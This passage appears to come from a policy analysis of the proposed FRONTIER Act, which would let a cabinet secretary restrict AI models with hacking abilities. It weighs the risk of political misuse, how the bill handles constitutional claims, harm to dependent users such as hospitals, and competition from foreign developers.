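The most serious objection is the risk of political misuse. The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to a member of the president's cabinet, who must consult an under secretary but need not follow the advice. It requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress must receive a copy within three days. Events in June support this concern. Rozenshtein pointed out that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic.

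The bill's exception for constitutional claims may not cover a claim like the one Anthropic won against the Pentagon. The exception protects claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. Anthropic argued that officials had used their powers to punish it for its speech. Read literally, the bill would make a developer wait for a final order before bringing that kind of claim. Courts usually require very clear wording before they accept such a delay, so a judge might read the exception more broadly.

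Anthropic's draft protects developers better from officials with a grudge, who would have to convince a judge before acting. But this would delay action when the danger is real. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act at once but ending the order after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

An order can also hurt people who depend on the model, including those it is meant to protect. In the Friday case, the hospitals' security staff might be using the same model to find the flaws the hackers are exploiting. The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to weigh such losses, but it allows exemptions for particular users, much like the one Lutnick gave American institutions on 26 June. A narrow order is much more practical if the developer can quickly identify hospitals and infrastructure operators.

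The last objection is that American developers would lose business to foreign ones. Rozenshtein thought in June that a long ban on a leading model could reduce confidence in the whole American AI industry. The FRONTIER Act would apply to foreign developers that do business in the United States, but an order would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there. Customers might therefore choose a foreign supplier whose service the US government cannot cut off, and hackers could do the same. The objection is weaker as an argument for keeping the present law, because customers learned in June that the government could already cut them off without a published standard or a deadline.
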